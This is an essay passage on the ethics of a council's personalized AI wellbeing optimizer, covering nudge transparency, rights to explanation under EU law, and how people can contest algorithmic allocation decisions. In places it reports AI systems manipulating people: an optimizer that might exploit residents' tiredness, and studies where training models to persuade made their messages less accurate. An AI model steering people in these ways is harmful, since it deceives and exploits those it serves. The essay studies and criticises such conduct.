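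Tailoring can also be kinder than treating everyone alike. Mills cites a savings message that led a minority of people to spend more, because they took it as permission to enjoy themselves now. A system that detected this could stop sending them the message. In Durham, North Carolina, employers emailed staff personal maps of bike, bus and walking routes to work. Six months later, these employees were 12% more likely than others to travel by means other than a car, according to bidt, a Bavarian research institute.

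### What has to be open

The publicity condition allows a method of influence only if its user could openly declare and defend it to the people influenced. Thaler and Sunstein, who take the idea from John Rawls, say a government shouldn't choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public, partly because exposure would embarrass it but more importantly because such secrecy shows citizens too little respect.

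A council could satisfy this wording without telling people how it is steering them, as long as it would be willing to tell them. Hansen and Jespersen argue in *Nudge and the manipulation of choice* (2013) that meeting the principle doesn't necessarily make a nudge acceptable.

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) wants governments to be open about each instance of influence as well as the type of influence they use. For example, a government could fight obesity by inserting subliminal images of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme. Even if it announced that it used such images, viewers couldn't tell when they were seeing one, so nobody could check whether the government had also inserted an advertisement for itself before an election.

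Disclosing every nudge, for example with a sign beside each plate of fruit, might go too far, since Bovens suspects that nudges "work best in the dark". As a compromise, Bovens requires that a watchful person be able, in principle, to spot each nudge and expose it. This protects minorities, because a majority may elect a government that likes nudging, and people who dislike it should at least be able to notice it. Pelle Guldborg Hansen's *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation* sets a slightly stricter test, requiring that people affected by a nudge can work out who is behind it, what it is for and how it works.

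### Why personalization strains the condition

A cafeteria has one display, so a customer who notices where the fruit is placed has found out how the manager treats everyone. The council's app can send different people different messages. If it can choose among 6 offers, 5 sending times, 4 tones and 5 opening lines, there are 600 versions of a message, and Ana can't work out from hers which one Ben received.

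People would learn only a little by comparing the messages on their phones. At one message a day to 80,000 adults, the system sends 29.2 million a year, and some of its influence is visible only across many of them. For example, late-evening invitations might go mostly to people who were recently bereaved, though each invitation looks harmless on its own. Omissions are even harder to notice. Yeung points out that leaving out relevant information can deceive people who have almost no way of detecting it, and Ben can't see the debt advice that the system withheld from him.

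The designers may not know either, because the system chooses each combination itself. Mills writes this as the probability of an outcome given any number of inputs, combined in a way that nobody specified beforehand. If a language model writes the messages, Ben may receive a sentence that no one at the council has read, and officials would have to find out what it said before they could defend it. By Hansen's test, residents could name the council as the source and wellbeing as the aim, but perhaps nobody could state the method.

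Finally, because the update rule keeps changing the system, any description of it soon goes out of date.

Longer notices won't solve this. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one encounters online would take 244 hours a year. She also describes Helen Nissenbaum's "transparency paradox", in which a notice detailed enough to inform people is too long for them to read.

### Isn't everyone influenced all the time?

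Defenders of nudging reply that no arrangement is neutral. Food has to be put somewhere, and its placement affects what people eat. Danaher (2017), in *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, finds this reasonable, but he reports critics' complaint that people who design defaults to increase saving hope that savers won't choose at all. Sunstein adds that nudges always leave people free to go their own way and are generally visible, as reminders and GPS directions are. The council's app must also list its services in some order, and an alphabetical list favours archery over yoga. It isn't obvious why a helpful order needs more explanation than an arbitrary one.

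Intent is part of the answer. Hansen and Jespersen argue that policymakers who deliberately intervene in people's lives take on responsibilities that don't come with accidental influences. But intent can't explain why the app needs closer watching than the cafeteria, because the cafeteria manager also has intentions, and the optimizer's designers may have none about any particular message.

Unlike a fixed rule such as listing options alphabetically, an adaptive optimizer might learn that a person agrees to things when tired, and it could exploit this without anyone having decided to. Whoever runs an adaptive system should therefore have a duty to disclose how it steers people, whether or not they meant to use a particular weakness.

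In *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, De Marco and Douglas argue that people can resist a nudge that isn't transparent. A resident can certainly ignore an invitation without knowing why it came, but that doesn't let her judge the policy behind it. In *Power to nudge*, Schmidt sets out the objection that nudges are less conspicuous than taxes and mandates and so harder to bring under democratic control. That objection applies even if every nudge is easy to refuse.

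### The emotional contagion experiment

In January 2012 researchers altered the News Feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for a week. They hid some of friends' positive posts from one group and some of friends' negative posts from another, then counted the emotional words in the users' own later posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand, and slightly more negative ones. The effect was tiny, but when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014, they met widespread protest.

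Facebook said that users had given informed consent by accepting its terms of service. Yeung doubts that either side had such an experiment in mind when users accepted them. If so, the terms couldn't have specified it. But Facebook could have told the affected users beforehand and let them opt out. Five months later its chief technology officer acknowledged that the company had mishandled the study and announced a stricter internal review.

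A council couldn't answer the people who objected by showing that its own experiments were harmless, because harm wasn't their main complaint. An optimizer experiments constantly, and if it withholds some offers at random, some residents go without help so that the system can learn. Mills calls this the burden of experimentation and gives the example of Google Maps, which has reportedly sent drivers along slower routes to gather data on roads it knew little about. The council would have to disclose that it runs such trials and what it varies in them.

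### Do nudges survive disclosure?

The evidence so far suggests that the council wouldn't have to choose between honesty and results, contrary to Bovens's view that nudges work best when hidden. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 comparisons from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.23.

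This small advantage may not be real. Studies with striking results are more likely to be published. Two methods of correcting for this put the advantage at about zero, but a third raised it to 0.40. When Bruns and colleagues looked only at studies that also had a group with no nudge, the advantage disappeared. The data better support the claim that disclosure does no damage than the claim that it helps.

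Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reached a similar conclusion but gave reasons for caution. In several experiments, only about half the participants, or fewer, could correctly answer a simple question about the disclosure they had just seen. Many participants were paid workers on online platforms, where researchers approve their work, and some disclosures in effect asked them to help the researchers. They may have complied to please the researchers. In one of the exceptions, telling people about a default that donated part of their bonus to charity cut the share who donated from 62% to 50%.

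The experiments also do not look much like the council's app. Of the 117 comparisons that Bruns and colleagues collected, 103 involve defaults and only two come from field experiments, both about food. In 2022 Mills knew of no study testing a transparent hypernudge.

People may also react differently to a policy when they stop to think about it, as *Thinking about default enrollment lowers vaccination intentions and public support in G7 countries* (2024) reports. In this case openness had a drawback, but a council that gets its results only because residents haven't thought about the policy would struggle to defend it to them.

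In *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare* (2024), Gerver, Banerjee and John asked 1,518 UK citizens whether they agreed to be nudged, then made a charity donation the default for everyone, whatever they had answered. The default worked as well on those who had refused as on those who had agreed. An optimizer that recorded only the donations would count the nudge as a success in both groups.

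### How strong is the influence?

The publicity condition would matter less if nudges hardly worked. A 2022 review by Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and got 0.04. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, summarizes a later review of 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies. That review's corrected average was also indistinguishable from zero, and it found no reliable way to tell in advance which nudges would work.

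Some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that effects still vary widely under the corrected models, and that in Maier and colleagues' model the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26. The near-zero average depends on assuming that effects spread evenly around their centre, so that roughly as many nudges backfire as succeed. Yet 91% of the published estimates are positive, so either researchers have left a great many failures unpublished or few nudges backfire.

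The average effect of nudges is discouraging, and it is a sensible guide for a council that picks one nudge and applies it to everybody. The spread of effects matters more for an optimizer, because it tries many nudges and keeps the ones that work on each person.

AI systems can steer people by arguing with them. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the person, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts and the AI and human opponents weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without the facts, it was about as persuasive as a human.

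*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a much larger study, found a smaller effect from personalization. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues, and personalizing the arguments increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue raised it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A council that worried only about personal data would therefore miss the bigger risk that optimizing messages for agreement may produce false ones.

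Labels don't seem to make such messages less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans policy arguments written by AI, which moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI had written the argument made no significant difference, although nearly all of them believed the label. So the council could label its messages without losing much effect, but it couldn't count on the labels to protect people from being swayed.

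### What the council could publish

No single disclosure covers a personalized system, but three together might come close. The first is a public register of techniques, and the system would be technically unable to use any that isn't listed. The wording would have to be specific. Yeung's first sample notice for Facebook states that an algorithm arranges the feed to foster the company's commercial success, which is true but tells users almost nothing about whether the feed also favours certain politicians.

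"We use data to support your wellbeing" would be too vague. The council could write that it sends reminders at times when residents have replied before, tells them how many neighbours have joined, and books some places automatically unless they cancel. Officials would find it much harder to print "we contact people when they are tired, because they agree more often". Having to write the entry is a useful test, since a technique that officials are ashamed to list fails the publicity condition. The test doesn't settle whether their reasons for using the other techniques are good enough.

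Each message also needs a short notice that answers Hansen's questions about source, aim and method, with a button that shows the other versions the system could have sent. Ana could then see what the app sends other people, which would restore some of what the cafeteria customer has. The notice should also say whether the message is part of an experiment. Many participants misunderstood the disclosures in Michaelsen's review, so the council should test whether residents understand its notices.

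Only records can show the full pattern of steering, so the council would log every decision, including decisions to send nothing. Each entry would give the message, if any, the alternatives, the data used, the predicted gain and the system version. Independent auditors could then check whether bereaved people get more late-evening invitations, or whether residents of one postcode are never told about debt advice. The log would contain sensitive information about what each resident responds to, so the council would need strict limits on who can open it and how long it is kept.

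### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that steer people through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under certain conditions. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

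The ban covers a system that has this effect even if its makers didn't intend it, so a council couldn't excuse itself by saying that the optimizer found the technique on its own. Disclosure isn't a complete defence, because the Act's preamble includes techniques that people know about but still can't control or resist. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely.

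Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. Most wellbeing nudges remain legal because they fall below the harm threshold. Getting a tired man to join a walking group may be manipulative, but it is unlikely to do him significant harm, and Article 5 doesn't require anyone to tell him how he was steered.

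## What reasons does the system owe, and to whom?

People can know exactly how a system steers them and still not know why it treats them as it does. Suppose Marta, who looks after a husband with dementia, uses the council's app to apply for respite care, in which a paid carer would take over one day a week. The council can fund 40 places. The optimizer predicts how much a place would raise each applicant's life satisfaction, multiplies the prediction by 1.5 for anyone who reports a current score below 5, and gives the places to the 40 applicants with the highest results. Marta reported a 5, and her predicted gain is 0.40. The last place goes to Tom, who reported a 6 and has a predicted gain of 0.50.

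### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

Marta might ask what caused the refusal. The council's records show her sister living with her, and the model predicts smaller gains for carers who have help at home. Without that entry, her predicted gain would have been 0.55 and she would have ranked above Tom. This explains the refusal, but would do so equally well if the entry were false or the rule cruel. To justify the refusal, the council has to show that turning her down was right.

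A justification for a decision can also have nothing to do with what caused it. If a judge convicts a guilty man on the toss of a coin, the evidence supports the verdict but didn't produce it. Similarly, an official could write respectable reasons for whatever the system chose. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) uses the term "mere justification" for an account that shows why an act was permissible but not how it came about.

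Technical tools for explaining AI systems can show which data affected a score. But *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, reports that researchers in Germany have shown the most popular methods can't tell people whether the decision about them was wrong.

### Why this target, why this policy, why me?

Marta could be asking three different things. If she wants to know why the council ranks carers by life satisfaction at all, she needs a political answer. The council could have favoured those who provide the most hours of care, or held a lottery. Councillors made that choice, so they have to defend it, rather than a caseworker who could only repeat their reasons. The record of their debate and vote should show those reasons.

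She might accept the target but doubt the policy. The department that runs the scheme would need evidence that respite care raises life satisfaction and that its predictions are accurate enough to rank people. If the predictions are typically wrong by 0.2 in either direction, the gap of 0.10 between Marta and Tom is weak grounds for ranking one above the other. The department would have to explain why it didn't draw lots among applicants whose predictions were so close.

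Or Marta might want to know why she didn't get a place. The office handling her case can look up her data and tell her about the entry for her sister, which she can have corrected if her sister moved out last year. The office could also truthfully tell her that she would have got a place if she had reported a 4, since 0.40 × 1.5 is 0.60. But that wouldn't help her correct anything, and her neighbours would have a reason to report a 4 next year.

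A council can look open while answering the wrong question. Marta learns nothing about her sister's entry from the statement "We aim to improve everyone's wellbeing", and she can't learn from a printout of her data why life satisfaction should decide who gets a day off.

### Why the rest of the town needs reasons

Lazar argues that those who govern owe explanations first to the political community, and only then to the person affected. The right people must use power in the right way, and the community can't hold officials to those requirements unless it can tell whether they are meeting them. Lazar also compares authorization to consent, which counts for little when people don't know what they have agreed to. They also can't withdraw consent if they don't know it is in force.

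Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer chooses them at random, in secret, and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The town meant to give the constables authority, but none of them can show that they have it, and Lazar concludes that the attempt failed.

Suppose refusing Marta was right on the merits, but a software contractor had picked the 1.5 weight without asking anyone. Everyone in the town would then have a complaint about how the council reached the decision, even if Marta had none about the result.

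According to Lazar, the council must be able to explain a decision when someone asks, in terms any reasonably competent citizen can follow, but it doesn't have to explain every decision. When each decision matters little but together they matter a lot, as with the app's daily messages, an explanation of the whole system is more useful than an explanation of one message.

That account would cover the rules the system applied, the data it used, whether it treated like cases alike, and which people made the choices behind it. It wouldn't need to describe the model's inner workings. Lazar's example is Robodebt, an Australian system that sent thousands of people debt notices for benefits it judged they had been overpaid. Lawsuits revealed that the system had averaged incomes, a rule it should not have applied. Lazar would also want to know how fragile a result is. If two equally accurate versions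 of the council's model disagree about Marta and Tom, whoever chose between the versions in effect chose between the applicants, perhaps without realizing it.

Reuben Binns, whose work Lazar discusses, argues that organizations must justify algorithmic decisions to the people subject to them, and should do so with public reason in Rawls's sense. Under this standard, the council couldn't justify a decision to Marta by saying that happiness is the only thing worth having, because many reasonable people believe otherwise. It would have to defend life satisfaction as one of several things residents care about, and explain why the others count for less here.

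Lazar replies that a good justification shows only that power was used for a good end. It doesn't show how officials reached the decision or whether they had the authority to make it, and people may need an explanation most when a decision can't be justified. Lazar also thinks that putting the reasons on the public record, where people can object to them, probably matters more than giving reasons everyone could accept. The council should do both, since Marta and the other residents need reasons for different purposes.

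### Reasons that a legislature would recognize

Some political theorists set a stricter test for officials who apply the law. Under this test, an official's decision has democratic authority only if it serves the lawmakers' aims, the reasons for it connect those aims to the facts of the case, and the people affected have access to those reasons.

Decisions made by machine learning seem to fail this test. Police can fine a driver because they measured her speeding, but not because she drives a sports car, even if sports car owners speed more often. Yet the optimizer refused Marta because carers with records like hers had gained less. It may also be impossible to say what "like hers" means, because the model stores the pattern across many numbers that nobody can interpret.

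The argument is strongest for punishment, which depends on what someone did. To allocate respite care by benefit, the council has to predict how much each person would gain, and any prediction, including a doctor's prognosis, relies on how similar people fared. If the law tells the council to help those who would gain most, a statistical reason is the right kind. Britain allocates donor livers on much the same basis.

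But if the law says carers should get respite according to need, the optimizer has a different objective, and better predictions won't fix that. Marta could be the most exhausted carer in town and still gain little from one day of respite a week.

Theorists who defend the stricter test would still allow machine learning in public offices for steps that officials never had to explain, such as matching a driver's face to a licence. They would also accept a system that nobody can fully explain if the decision to introduce it was public and reasoned, and if people rather than machines heard the appeals.

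### Aren't officials just as hard to understand?

A police officer who recognizes a suspect usually can't say how. A caseworker who refuses Marta may not know her own motives and may make up a reason afterwards. It seems unfair to demand better explanations from software.

Lazar answers that an explanation can be useful without revealing what the decision-maker was thinking. The caseworker's file can show what procedure she followed, what evidence she had and whether she was entitled to decide. The council can keep the same records for an optimizer. But a written reason also commits the person who gives it to applying it consistently. If the caseworker writes that Marta has help at home, Marta can ask why another applicant with help at home got a place. She can't make that argument from a score of 0.40, and next month's model might produce a different score from the same facts.

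Others say that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors understand. Lazar agrees about the patient, but points out that trials have tested the treatment, and that patients have good reason to trust doctors who want them to recover. Governments and companies that use AI often can't offer either assurance. The council could run a trial of respite care, but nobody can observe what would have happened to Marta if she had been given a place, and a council short of money doesn't always share her aims.

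System-level reasons are probably enough for an invitation to a walking group, but not in Marta's case, because a report on the model's average accuracy wouldn't show that her sister has moved out.

### "This raises the average"

The council might tell Marta that it refused her because doing so raised average life satisfaction, which is its objective. By its own figures, choosing Tom added 0.10 points to the total, which raises the average across 80,000 adults by about a millionth of a point.

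Rawls objected to this kind of reasoning in general, arguing that utilitarianism doesn't take the separateness of persons seriously. A person can sensibly accept a painful afternoon at the dentist to avoid years of toothache, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarians, who want to maximize total wellbeing, weigh gains against losses across a whole society in the same way. But nobody lives all those lives at once, so Tom's gain doesn't make up for Marta's loss.

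The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. He compares objections by what each person stands to lose and doesn't add up the small gains of many people. In his example, a technician at a television station is trapped under equipment and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him straight away, however many viewers there are.

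Suppose a place on the respite scheme raises a carer's life satisfaction by 0.5 points for a year. The optimizer calculates that the council would raise the town's average by 0.001 points if it spent the money on a more cheerful app instead.

Respite care: 40 carers × 0.5 = 20 WELLBYs

Cheerful app: 80,000 adults × 0.001 = 80 WELLBYs

The optimizer would close the scheme. If every adult gained 0.001 points, the carers could reasonably object, because each of those gains would be far smaller than each carer's loss. But the average would also rise by 0.001 if 80 people gained one point each, and each of them would have a stronger claim than a carer. So the carers can't tell from the average alone whether they have a good objection.

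Utilitarians have a good reply. A resident who doesn't know whether she will be one of the 40 carers has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being one, so her expected loss from closing the scheme is 0.00025 points, a quarter of her expected gain. She might well choose the app. When Cooper and colleagues put people in a similar position, the median participant accepted a policy under which one person in ten would lose. Scanlon's test is also harder to defend when one person's loss is only slightly larger than the loss each of many others would bear, since most of us think numbers should count for something in such cases.

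A gamble is easier to accept when losses are likely to even out over time. But an optimizer that applies the same rule for years will often keep passing over the people whose lives are hardest to improve. If Marta's predicted gain from respite care is low, her predicted gain from the next scheme may be low too. The council could count earlier refusals in her favour, which would lower total wellbeing slightly.

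Marta could more easily accept a reason that compares her with another person, such as that Tom would gain more from this place than she would. She could still point out that she was worse off to begin with. The council would then have to say how much that should matter, which it can't do by citing the average.

### What European law requires now

If the town were in the EU, Marta would have some legal rights to an explanation. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that her credit wasn't good enough. The credit company told her little except that it had weighted certain data about her equally.

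The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex they are, so that she can understand which of her data it used and contest the decision. Giving her a formula or a list of every step isn't enough. It could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, the kind of answer Marta got about her sister. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that claims trade secrets must show them to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

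This right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, so a council might argue that it doesn't apply because an official signed off every refusal. German judges considered a related question about SCHUFA, a credit bureau whose scores banks and shops use. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SCHUFA won four appeals on 21 October 2026 and the cases went back to a lower court. But the judges also said that if a score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against each other. By similar reasoning, a council whose officials approve almost everything the system recommends might also have to explain its scores.

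Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a decision isn't fully automated. People can ask whoever uses a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include access to essential services, so Marta's application would probably qualify, but an invitation to a walking group probably wouldn't.

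Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force a few days earlier, left Article 86 unchanged but postponed the rules that define high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation may therefore apply before any system legally counts as high-risk. Public authorities using such systems by then may have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change the design. The regulation also postpones the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved, and people who don't know that are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

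National courts have asked the EU court what Article 86 means. One question, published by EU Law Radar, is whether an expert's check of the AI system's result is enough. If so, people could get a justification without an explanation. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, argued in May that neither of the two pending cases could succeed under Article 86 yet.

Both laws mainly help people who ask "why me?". They don't give other residents a right to ask why the council chose its target, and they are of little use to someone like Ben, who can't see the offers the system withheld.

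## Can people challenge the objective, or only decisions in their own case?

Marta could win a place if her record was wrong, but some people have no mistake to point to. Suppose the council also runs a support service that sends a trained worker to each client once a week. The optimizer gives its 100 places to the applicants with the highest predicted gain in life satisfaction, again counting gains to anyone below 5 one and a half times. Denise has lived with severe pain and depression for twenty years and rates her life at 2. The system predicts that a place would raise her rating by 0.2 points, which counts as 0.3. The last place goes to Callum, who rates his life at 6 and has a predicted gain of 0.45.

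Denise appeals. An officer checks her records, finds no mistake, repeats the calculation and gets 0.3 again. The refusal stands because it is correct by the council's objective. For Denise to match Callum, gains to unhappy people would have to count 2.25 times as much. She would probably need a higher weight than that to win a place, because it would also raise other unhappy applicants' scores. The council could change the weight, or instead give places to people in the most severe need, whatever they are likely to gain, but the officer has no power to do either.

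### Five targets and the routes to them

Denise could aim a challenge at five different parts of the system. Some of the routes below exist only in certain countries.

| Target | What Denise might argue | Routes that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | My records leave out a hospital stay | Correction of records, internal review |
| Decision | You overlooked something about my situation | Human review under GDPR Article 22, merits review |
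| Model | It underestimates how much people with long-term illness gain | Audit, ombudsman, group action |
| Objective | Places should go to people in the greatest need | Judicial review if the objective is unlawful, petition to change the rule |
| Use of automation | No computer should rank people for this | Article 22, judicial review, group action |

Article 22 of the GDPR generally bans the significant, fully automated decisions that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers, with exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that a law authorizes. Where the exception is consent or a contract, people can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021, *Conceptualising Contestability*). A council would probably rely on a law instead, and that law must include its own safeguards. Official guidance suggests that the organization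 should review the decision internally, but doesn't specify how. If the reviewer's job is to apply the council's objective, Denise will get the same answer she got from the computer.

Reviews of government decisions have similar limits. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes the Australian system, in which a merits reviewer considers whether an official reached the right decision, given the facts, the law and the policy. The reviewer can replace the decision, but Denise's refusal was right under the policy. In judicial review, judges consider only whether officials decided lawfully. They could consider the objective if, for example, the law required the council to allocate support by need, but they would usually send the matter back for the council to decide again. An ombudsman or an auditor can look for faults across thousands of cases that no single appeal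 would reveal, such as a model that underrates people with long-term illness.

A petition to change the rule fits Denise's complaint best. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act gives people the right to ask a federal agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. The agency can refuse, but it generally has to give brief reasons. Denise could use an equivalent right against the council without showing that anyone had made a mistake in her case.

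### How Dutch campaigners stopped a whole system

In 2020 a Dutch court struck down the law behind System Risk Indication (SyRI), an automated system the government used to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Public bodies, such as a town council and the tax office, asked the social affairs minister to run a project, usually in one neighbourhood. An agency replaced names with codes, linked the bodies' files and compared them with a risk model. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including people's work, housing, debts and pensions. If the model flagged someone, the agency restored the name and passed the file to government analysts, who decided whether to report the person as worth investigating. Officials didn't have to tell people that they had been reported, although people could ask.

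Seven claimants sued in March 2018. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (The Hague District Court, 2020), the court turned away the two individuals because they couldn't show a concrete link between SyRI and their own lives. It wasn't enough that the law might expose anyone's data. That test is hard to pass when the state doesn't tell people what it has done with their records. The court also turned away a council that speaks for benefit claimants because it had no legal personality. But Dutch law lets interest groups sue on behalf of the people they represent, so four groups could continue, supported by a trade union.

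The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government should use new technology to do it. But the European Convention on Human Rights requires a fair balance between such aims and respect for private life. The judges added that people who don't trust the government to protect their privacy are less willing to give it data. The court found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and declared that the law's central provisions had no binding effect.

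A disability charity could bring a similar case for people like Denise, even if none of them knew how the system had used their data. But the case would probably not change the system's objective. The Dutch judges said it wasn't their job to weigh the competing interests themselves. A court that followed them could stop the council's system for being too secretive, but the council could then pass clearer rules and go on ranking people by predicted gain.

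### What affected people ask for

Even if people had a right to challenge the objective, many would start with their own case. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors. Participants imagined getting a letter in which their city accused them of renting out their home illegally, warned of a fine of up to €21,750 and mentioned that it used AI in its investigations. The scenario was based on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed as of January 2024.

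All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The researchers gave them a list of factors with scores, such as +3.87 for the street code, but the list didn't show what they had done wrong. Participants who knew little about AI mostly saw no use in learning how the system worked. Some participants questioned the system itself, but only when they imagined they had never rented out the home and would struggle to prove it.

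Participants thought a challenge to the system would work better if many people joined it. One pictured a "small nerdy rebellion against the AI system". Many wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They also thought it unfair for people to have to correct a computer's mistakes, and a few wanted compensation for their time.

All the participants had university degrees, and none had received such a letter in real life. Some found grounds for complaint in the information sheet about the system, but a few admitted they wouldn't have read it outside the interview. Denise has less energy to spare than they did. The people who most need a right to challenge the objective would rarely use it if each refused person had to notice the fault themselves.

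In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) asked 14 experts in the design and regulation of AI about an algorithm that France's family benefits agency, CAF, had used to detect welfare fraud. The experts considered explanations and appeals from the perspectives of a claimant the algorithm had flagged and of the agency. They thought that individual appeals mainly serve individual interests, and that joint challenges such as class actions would do more to change a pattern of decisions. But they felt that EU law hadn't developed such challenges far enough. They also warned that neither explanations nor individual appeals can help much when the policy behind the system is the problem.

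Schmude and colleagues recommend opening design decisions to public debate early, with a focus on values instead of technical details. Early debate would have helped Denise if a participant had thought of people whose lives are hard to improve. But participants can't foresee everyone a system will pass over, so the council would also need a way to hear objections after the system starts.

### What happens when people push back

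*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people made demands of those responsible for an AI system. People challenged everything from a single wrong answer to the idea behind a system. In Argentina, for example, critics argued that a system for predicting teenage pregnancy oversimplified a social problem. The organizations they challenged denied responsibility, played down the harm, disputed people's right to challenge them, defended the technology, kept its workings secret, or made small concessions and delayed the rest.

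Two American cases resemble Denise's because the systems decided how much help disabled people received. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set hours of home care cut them substantially for nearly half of recipients. The state gave exceptions or adjustments to some of the people who sued but resisted auditing or changing the algorithm, so everyone else remained under the same rule.

In Idaho, the state claimed that its formula for setting care budgets was a trade secret. Claimants couldn't examine the formula, so they argued that the state had given them no fair chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a commitment to replace the system, but the state still hadn't fully carried it out by 2026, fourteen years into the dispute. Pi and colleagues recommend arguing from fair procedure like this, and it can work when a government hides its methods. The argument would help Denise less if the council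 had published its formula and given her a proper hearing.

In the cases Pi and colleagues studied, challenges succeeded quickly when people could see the harm, knew who had caused it and could point to a cheap alternative. In 2020, British students forced the government to withdraw an exam-grading algorithm and use teachers' assessments instead. Denise, like Marta, would find it harder to show what she has lost. The study relied on public sources, so it leaves out people who complained quietly and got nowhere.

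### The case against ranking people by prediction

Denise might also argue that the council shouldn't use predictions to allocate support at all. She could draw on *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which identifies seven shortcomings of systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then decide how to treat that person. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages and chose eight consequential examples, including tools for pre-trial detention, hiring and child protection.

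As with unemployment programmes, an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. A school may correctly predict that a pupil will leave, but extra tutoring won't stop her if her family is moving away. The optimizer is at least designed to predict how much an intervention would help.

Systems also predict proxies, as when courts use arrests to measure crime. In Denise's case, a rise from 2 to 2.2 might poorly measure the benefit of visits that kept her out of hospital.

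The data may come from different circumstances. One hospital model predicted fewer readmissions for patients with asthma because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Denise's prediction could be wrong in the opposite direction. If earlier services gave people with long-term illness only a few short visits, the model would predict little benefit from support, even if weekly visits would help them more.

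Predictions about people are also often less accurate than their sellers suggest. Epic, an American health technology company, claimed that its sepsis prediction tool scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Independent researchers measured 0.63.

Errors can fall unevenly on different groups, and better engineering can't always fix this. If one group reoffends more often than another, a risk score that means the same thing for both groups can't also wrongly flag the same share of people in each. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more.

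Proper appeals use up much of the money that automation saves, because people need explanations, access to their data and someone to review the result. Wang and colleagues found no satisfactory appeals process in any of their eight examples. They cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a warning, in which the authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud and the cabinet eventually resigned.

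Finally, people change their behaviour in response to the rules. Life Years from Transplant, a proposed score for allocating kidneys, would have favoured patients likely to gain the most years of life. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant, which would have given people a reason to take less care of their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal was rejected.

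Wang and colleagues concluded in their 2023 draft that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so those who build and use them should have to justify them. In the version published in 2024, they argue that these systems fail "on their own terms", meaning that the systems don't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their makers promise.

The evidence is weaker for some of the eight systems, where it comes from similar products or the researchers' own reasoning. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues have argued that many policy problems need only a good forecast, just as deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires knowing only whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues looked for real problems of that kind and found none. The support service isn't one, because its purpose is to change the outcome.

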